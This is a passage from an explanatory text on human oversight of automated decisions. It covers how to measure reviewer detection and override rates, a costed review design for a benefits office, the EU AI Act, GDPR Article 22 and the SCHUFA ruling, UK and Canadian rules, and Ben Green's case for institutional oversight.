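In the three-month study of statistics tutors described earlier, researchers tried six changes to a working system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports that five of them let tutors filter conversations, save some for later, share them with each other, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The sixth was the one-off update to the assistant.

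Tutors liked choosing which conversations to review, and sharing them gave the group a sense of community. Seven of the eight rated their mastery of the work higher after the changes. But most did not rate the work as more connected with other people, and ratings of how tolerable it was fell somewhat, perhaps because the end of term was busy. Tutors remained unsure what they were meant to correct. One saw a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another.

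The office has to write down when reviewers should intervene before they start, because an interface can't determine what counts as an error. Afterwards, it has to tell them what changed as a result of their review. Neither study measured detection, so it is uncertain how much making the work more satisfying improves a review. Choosing their own cases can motivate reviewers, but the errors they find that way won't show how common errors are. Assigning some cases at random and letting reviewers choose the others would be a reasonable compromise.

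Productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly can undermine a well-designed review, and Gaube and colleagues warn against them. A reviewer's other duties can also conflict with oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interviews and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who appear less suitable, the manager can't do both. Giving the oversight to someone else would remove the conflict, though that person might know less about the job.

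### How to tell whether a review works

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a reviewer gathers evidence until she has enough to justify stepping in. If she steps in on weaker evidence, she will correct more errors but also spoil more correct outputs. A reviewer who overrides everything catches every error, so an office has to measure the rate of spoiled outputs as well as the detection rate, and then apply the condition given earlier for when overrides raise accuracy.

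| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Count how many planted errors reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Rate of spoiled outputs | Have someone independent re-examine overrides, and divide the wrong ones by the number of correct outputs | The number of correct outputs is an estimate unless an audit has checked them |
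| Time per case | Use the software's logs, separately for easy and hard files | A file can be open on the screen while nobody reads it |
| Outcomes | Audit a random sample of final decisions and track harm to claimants | Successful appeals miss people who never appealed |

Time per case is most useful for identifying reviews that were too quick to be adequate. A caseworker who approves a 30-page file in 20 seconds has not read it, but one who takes half an hour may still miss an error. Outcomes matter most, but they take time to appear and depend on more than the review. For example, claimants might win fewer appeals because decisions have improved, or because a new form has made appealing harder.

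The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but you can learn very little from it alone. For example, three reviewers who each check 1,000 files and override 20 all have a rate of 2%, even if they differ in how many errors they catch.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
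| Misses most errors | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 116 |

The same low rate can come from a perfect review, a weak one or a harmful one. It becomes informative once the office knows how often the software is wrong, because reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides:

detection rate ≤ override rate / error rate

If an audit finds that 10% of outputs are wrong, a 2% override rate means that reviewers catch at most 20% of the errors. The same override rate could mean that they catch every error if only 2% of outputs are wrong. A minimum quota of overrides would be a bad target because reviewers could meet it by changing correct outputs.

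### A specification for the benefits office

Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims a month. The software is right on 99.5% of the 9,000 routine files and 90% of the 1,000 unusual ones, so without review it would make 45 errors on routine files and 100 on unusual ones. A wrong decision costs £2,000 on average. The office could set up its review as follows:

1. A caseworker reviews every unusual file. She records her decision and the income figure she used before the screen shows the software's answer, which comes with the page and month of each figure. The software has already stored its answer and can't see hers. She then makes the final decision and gives a one-line reason, whether or not she agrees with the software.
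2. Nobody reviews more than 18 files a day, and no one's pay or promotion depends on how many files they close. Before starting, caseworkers practise on 30 real failures of the software, and they get new examples after each update.
3. Each month the office mixes in 100 planted errors, built from closed files. Caseworkers learn at once whether they caught them, and the system removes these files before it produces any letters.
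4. A second caseworker decides afresh every real file on which the first overrode the software, along with an equal number on which they agreed. She sees neither earlier answer. If she disagrees with an override, a supervisor looks at the evidence and settles it.
5. Software decides the routine files, but auditors thoroughly re-examine 300 of them each month, chosen at random. Any claimant can also ask for a caseworker who has the power to change the decision.
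6. A named manager can suspend the software for a type of claim. When a caseworker reports a pattern of errors, the manager replies within a week to say what will change.

Reviewing 1,100 files each month, including the planted ones, takes about three full-time caseworkers. If each review costs £20, the monthly total is £22,000. Suppose the caseworkers catch 60% of the real errors in the reviewed files and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs. They will correct 60 decisions and make 18 correct ones wrong, leaving 103 wrong decisions out of 10,000, compared with 145 without review.

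The second caseworker then reviews 156 files, 78 with overrides and 78 without, which costs £3,120. If she and the supervisor uphold 54 of the 60 good overrides and reverse 12 of the 18 bad ones, the number of wrong decisions falls to 97. That saves a further £12,000, not counting any errors she finds in the files without overrides.

The office uses the audit to check whether routine files still don't need review. It costs £9,000 a month if re-examining each file costs £30. A £20 check that catches 60% of errors is worthwhile only if more than about 1.67% of files are wrong. If auditors find eight errors or fewer in the 900 files they examine over three months, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below that threshold. If they find more, caseworkers should start reviewing the kinds of routine file in which the errors occurred.

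In total, the arrangement costs £34,120 a month and prevents 48 wrong decisions, worth £96,000. But if tired caseworkers caught only 20% of the errors and still wrongly changed 2% of the correct outputs, it would cost £32,520 and prevent only 12 wrong decisions, worth £24,000, assuming the second reading worked as well as before. The manager would see the drop in the planted-error results within a month or two, and could then cut the caseload or change the training. If neither worked, the manager could take unusual claims away from the software.

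## Legal duties of oversight and the institutional alternative

The benefits office reviews its software's decisions because preventing errors saves more than the review costs. If the office were in the European Union, it would soon have to arrange human oversight even if doing so saved no money. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that decide who gets benefits. Older data protection law also protects claimants against some fully automated decisions.

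### What providers and deployers must do

The AI Act splits the duty between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law with its 2026 amendments, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

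- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs, especially power and knowledge. But neither sets a maximum caseload or a minimum detection rate. If an office gave a well-trained caseworker full authority but assigned them 400 files a day, a court would have to decide whether they had the necessary support.

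The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is stricter. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. A wrong match can do serious harm in those fields, so the people who most need a second check may not get one.

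None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in certain fields. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as some medical devices.

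Systems already on the market by then can avoid the new duties until their design changes significantly. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a benefits office may be able to keep its present software for years before Article 14 applies. The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's learning, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

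### Why awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency, which led Danish physicians to discount accurate AI predictions. A provider trying to limit its legal risk may therefore encourage overseers to override the system too often. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this would harm the deployer and the people affected.

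People can also be aware of a bias without avoiding it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their computer aid could be wrong, but still followed most of its false instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will think a notice in the manual is enough to meet the duty. They argue that the law should require measures to make automation bias less likely, because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight.

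The provider can't address automation bias alone. It controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how carefully people check the system's output. Automation bias is mentioned only in the provider's duty. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must also address the causes they control, but no court has tested this reading because the duties don't apply yet.

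Even then, enforcement would be difficult. A caseworker who approves one wrong refusal may have deferred to the software, or she may have read the file and misjudged it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking timestamps for signs of inattention. But experts can use timestamps to identify only the reviews that were too quick.

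Sometimes there is no agreement on what the right output was. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example in which a provider defines fair hiring software as software that selects every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the list fails the provider's test, although inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The overseer has to protect the applicants' fundamental rights and isn't bound by that test. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If she approves the list, she may have judged it correctly or deferred to the software. In the European Commission's own experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, which gives little reason to assume that she judged it correctly.

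### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, for instance when the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then offer safeguards such as a chance to contest the decision.

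The word "solely" left a gap when one company calculated a credit score and a bank employee refused a loan because of it. The bank could argue that a person had made the decision, and the scoring company that it had made none. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted the data. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

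The judgment makes it legally important how much people actually rely on a score. If a company sold fraud scores to the benefits office and caseworkers nearly always followed them, the company could not safely assume that a caseworker's signature took its scores outside Article 22. But frequent agreement with the scores doesn't prove that a lender defers to them. Better evidence would be what the lender does when a score conflicts with other good information, such as proof that a debt has been repaid.

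*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, extends similar reasoning to systems that only make recommendations. It advises deployers to presume that a process is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed its assessments.

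The EDPS also warns deployers not to assume that software will refer a difficult case to a person. Unless its designers have specified when it should stop, it may produce an answer even when that answer is uncertain. For example, a benefits system should alert a caseworker when a claimant's income records conflict with the income she declared. Such an alert shows overseers when to use the power to intervene that Article 14 gives them.

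### Meaningful involvement in Britain and impact levels in Canada

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

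The UK regulator had taken a similar position before the Act. Under its 2020 guidance, quoted in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a decision is not exempt from Article 22 just because someone has "rubber-stamped" it. Reviewers must have the authority to disagree and must weigh all the available information. Green also cites a warning in the guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test, because even a perfect reviewer will rarely disagree with accurate software.

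The 2025 Act also lets organisations automate a wider range of significant decisions than before, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so an office whose human review is superficial has a reason to call that review meaningful. If no one challenges that description, the claimant gets neither a proper review nor the safeguards.

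Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which governs federal agencies, bases its requirements on a decision's likely impact. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, if the impact is likely to be "high" or "very high", a person must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision. The agency has to consider the likely impact before it uses the system, whereas under the British test the argument may start only after someone has been refused.

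### Green's case against oversight policies

Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. He sorted them into three groups and argued that none offers reliable protection.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR | A nominal reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
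| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to override the wrong outputs |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines it, and its usual components rarely help |

Many laws in the first group let people ask for human review after an automated decision. Green argues that the person has already been harmed by then, and may not know about this right or have the means to use it.

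Policies on meaningful oversight usually call for reviewers to have authority, understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green finds problems with all three. American judges already have the authority to override risk scores, and often use it to detain people whom the algorithm would release. Explaining an algorithm can make people trust its wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

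His second criticism is that human oversight makes bad systems look safe and shifts the blame for their failures to the people who operate them. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigation, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but he thinks the people who chose to buy and use such a system are more responsible than the officers who operated it.

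Green finds the same false comfort in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green argues that if a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. The court's general rule is not contradictory, because a score could reasonably influence some sentences without determining any. But showing that a score made no difference to one sentence does not justify using scores in others.

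Green's first criticism is too sweeping if it means that people can't oversee algorithms. He acknowledges that call screeners in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, and the radiologists at Northwell Health were right in most of their disagreements with the software. His survey also can't show how common each approach is worldwide, because he found the documents by searching, and ten of the 14 that emphasise discretion concern controversial American risk assessments. Still, he makes a strong point that lawmakers rarely ask for evidence before relying on a reviewer.

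He also argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides. That is right when the errors come from bad data or bad design, but less convincing when they come from missing facts that no algorithm could have had. A good system may need a person for those cases however much its designers improve it.

The second criticism applies even when reviewers do their job well. Someone who objects to mass surveillance would still object to facial recognition under perfect oversight, and by making the technology more accurate, that oversight might help the police expand surveillance.

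### Justification first, then public approval

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must get permission before it uses an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. The report must consider whether the use crosses a "red line", as Green thinks police facial recognition does. If the use doesn't cross one, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

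| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

Green calls an algorithm trustworthy when rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at the task, and outsiders can examine its code and data. Higher stakes require stronger evidence. A benefits office could automate checking whether someone's income is below a fixed limit, because that takes little discretion. Deciding whether hardship justifies an exception takes a lot, so the office could leave that to caseworkers.

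If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also has to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing the combination first with members of the public, then with the staff who would use the algorithm, before it affects anyone. Afterwards the agency keeps monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. For local government, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve departments' surveillance technology after a public report and discussion. For state and federal agencies, he suggests "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how it dealt with them. This is a weaker check because the agency itself makes the decision,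 though courts can review it.

In his 2023 article *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux shares this doubt about overseers, who he notes may lack competence or have bad incentives, but he wants to design institutions that allow for these failings. Democracies have long had the same problem with officials, and use elections, courts and divided powers so that they don't have to rely on every official being good. Laux applies similar principles to oversight, such as requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve, having groups decide, and letting courts review the result.

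A benefits office could follow him by rotating its reviewers, having an outside body audit them, and giving claimants access to a tribunal.

### What institutional oversight costs, and who would judge

Suppose the benefits office tests its planned review on 20 caseworkers, who each work through 150 closed files at £20 a file. The trial costs £60,000. If the report and the public review cost another £40,000, the total of £100,000, spread over three years, comes to 28p per claim for an office that decides 10,000 claims a month, but nearly £14 per claim for one that decides 200. Small offices could share a trial if their claimants are similar enough for the results to apply to each office.

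Waiting for approval may do more harm. Suppose caseworkers without the software would get 300 of those 10,000 decisions wrong each month, compared with 97 under the arrangement described earlier. If approval takes six months, claimants and the office would face 1,218 additional errors. But delay prevents harm if the system is bad. Holding back Robodebt's expansion for 13 weeks would have stopped about 260,000 notices.

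Software also changes after approval. If every update needed a council vote, suppliers would put off useful fixes, but evidence about last year's version may be of little use in judging this year's. As a compromise, the office could repeat its tests after each update and seek approval again only if error rates rise or it wants to use the software for something new.

An agency can judge reliability better than a single reviewer can, because it can audit hundreds of files and compare groups of claimants. But the agency may want the system approved. The officials who misled others about Robodebt could have written a persuasive report. The evidence of reliability should therefore come from an independent auditor who chooses which files to test.

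Respondents to the Rutgers survey did about as well on questions about AI as they would have by guessing, so there is little reason to expect voters to estimate a system's error rate well. Green's scheme doesn't require them to. Given a good estimate, they can decide how many wrong refusals to accept in return for faster payments, which is a question of values more than of technical skill. They can still choose badly, as Flint did when it gave up its pipe-finding tool. Claimants also need rights that a majority can't vote away, because most voters aren't claimants and may tolerate errors that fall on other people.

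Institutions can fail for the same reasons as individual reviewers. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but was told it would have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. The experts lacked information and authority, much like the Dutch civil servants and Colleen Taylor.

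Public approval could also create unwarranted confidence in a bad algorithm. The Ombudsman's favourable report made Robodebt harder to criticise, and a council vote might have the same effect. Green demands evidence that human oversight works before an agency relies on it, but offers no evidence that public approval leads to better decisions. If approval expired after a few years, the agency would at least have to produce new evidence.

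Green doesn't propose to abolish the review of individual cases, and institutional oversight can't replace it. A council that approves software with a 1% error rate has accepted 100 wrong decisions in every 10,000 without knowing whom they will affect. Someone like Catherine Taylor, whom a background check wrongly flagged, still needs a person to look at her record. Reviewers may also notice a new fault months before the next audit. Institutional oversight can help reviewers in ways they can't manage themselves, such as by lowering their caseload or removing software that no amount of checking would make acceptable.

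### What publishing error rates would tell citizens

Green's public reports would also help individual citizens, who see too few cases to work out how reliable a system is. Some of the figures should exist already, because the AI Act requires providers to document a high-risk system's expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups. Laux and Ruschemeier read this as information for deployers, who could publish it alongside audits of their own decisions.

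A single accuracy figure would be of little use. Suppose the benefits office makes 97 wrong decisions in 10,000, so it can truthfully claim 99% accuracy. If it refused 2,000 claims and 60 of those refusals were wrong, a refused claimant has a 3% chance of having been wrongly refused, three times the error rate that the accuracy figure implies. If 30 of the 60 wrong refusals were among 200 claimants with irregular wages, the chance for someone in that group is 15%.

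These differences could affect whether she appeals. Suppose an appeal takes £50 worth of her time and corrects 80% of wrong refusals, each of which costs the claimant £2,000. The table shows what an appeal would be worth on average if she had no other information about her case.

| Figure she relies on | Chance that the refusal is wrong | Average value of an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 1% | £16 |
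| Error rate for all refusals | 3% | £48 |
| Error rate for refusals of people with irregular wages | 15% | £240 |

Only the last figure would persuade her to appeal. But she often knows things about her own case that the statistics don't include. If the refusal letter gives the wrong income, she has a good reason to appeal whatever the average is.

Someone who uses the office's chatbot can do more with such figures, because she can ignore its answers. If the office reported that the chatbot was right about payment dates 99% of the time but about irregular wages only 80% of the time, she could trust it on payment dates and phone the office about irregular wages. Unlike a general warning, this would improve the resolution of her trust.

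People might not act on the figures, as Bauhs and Cooke found with users of an expert system. The figures would also have to come from random audits, because successful appeals alone would leave out anyone who never appealed.
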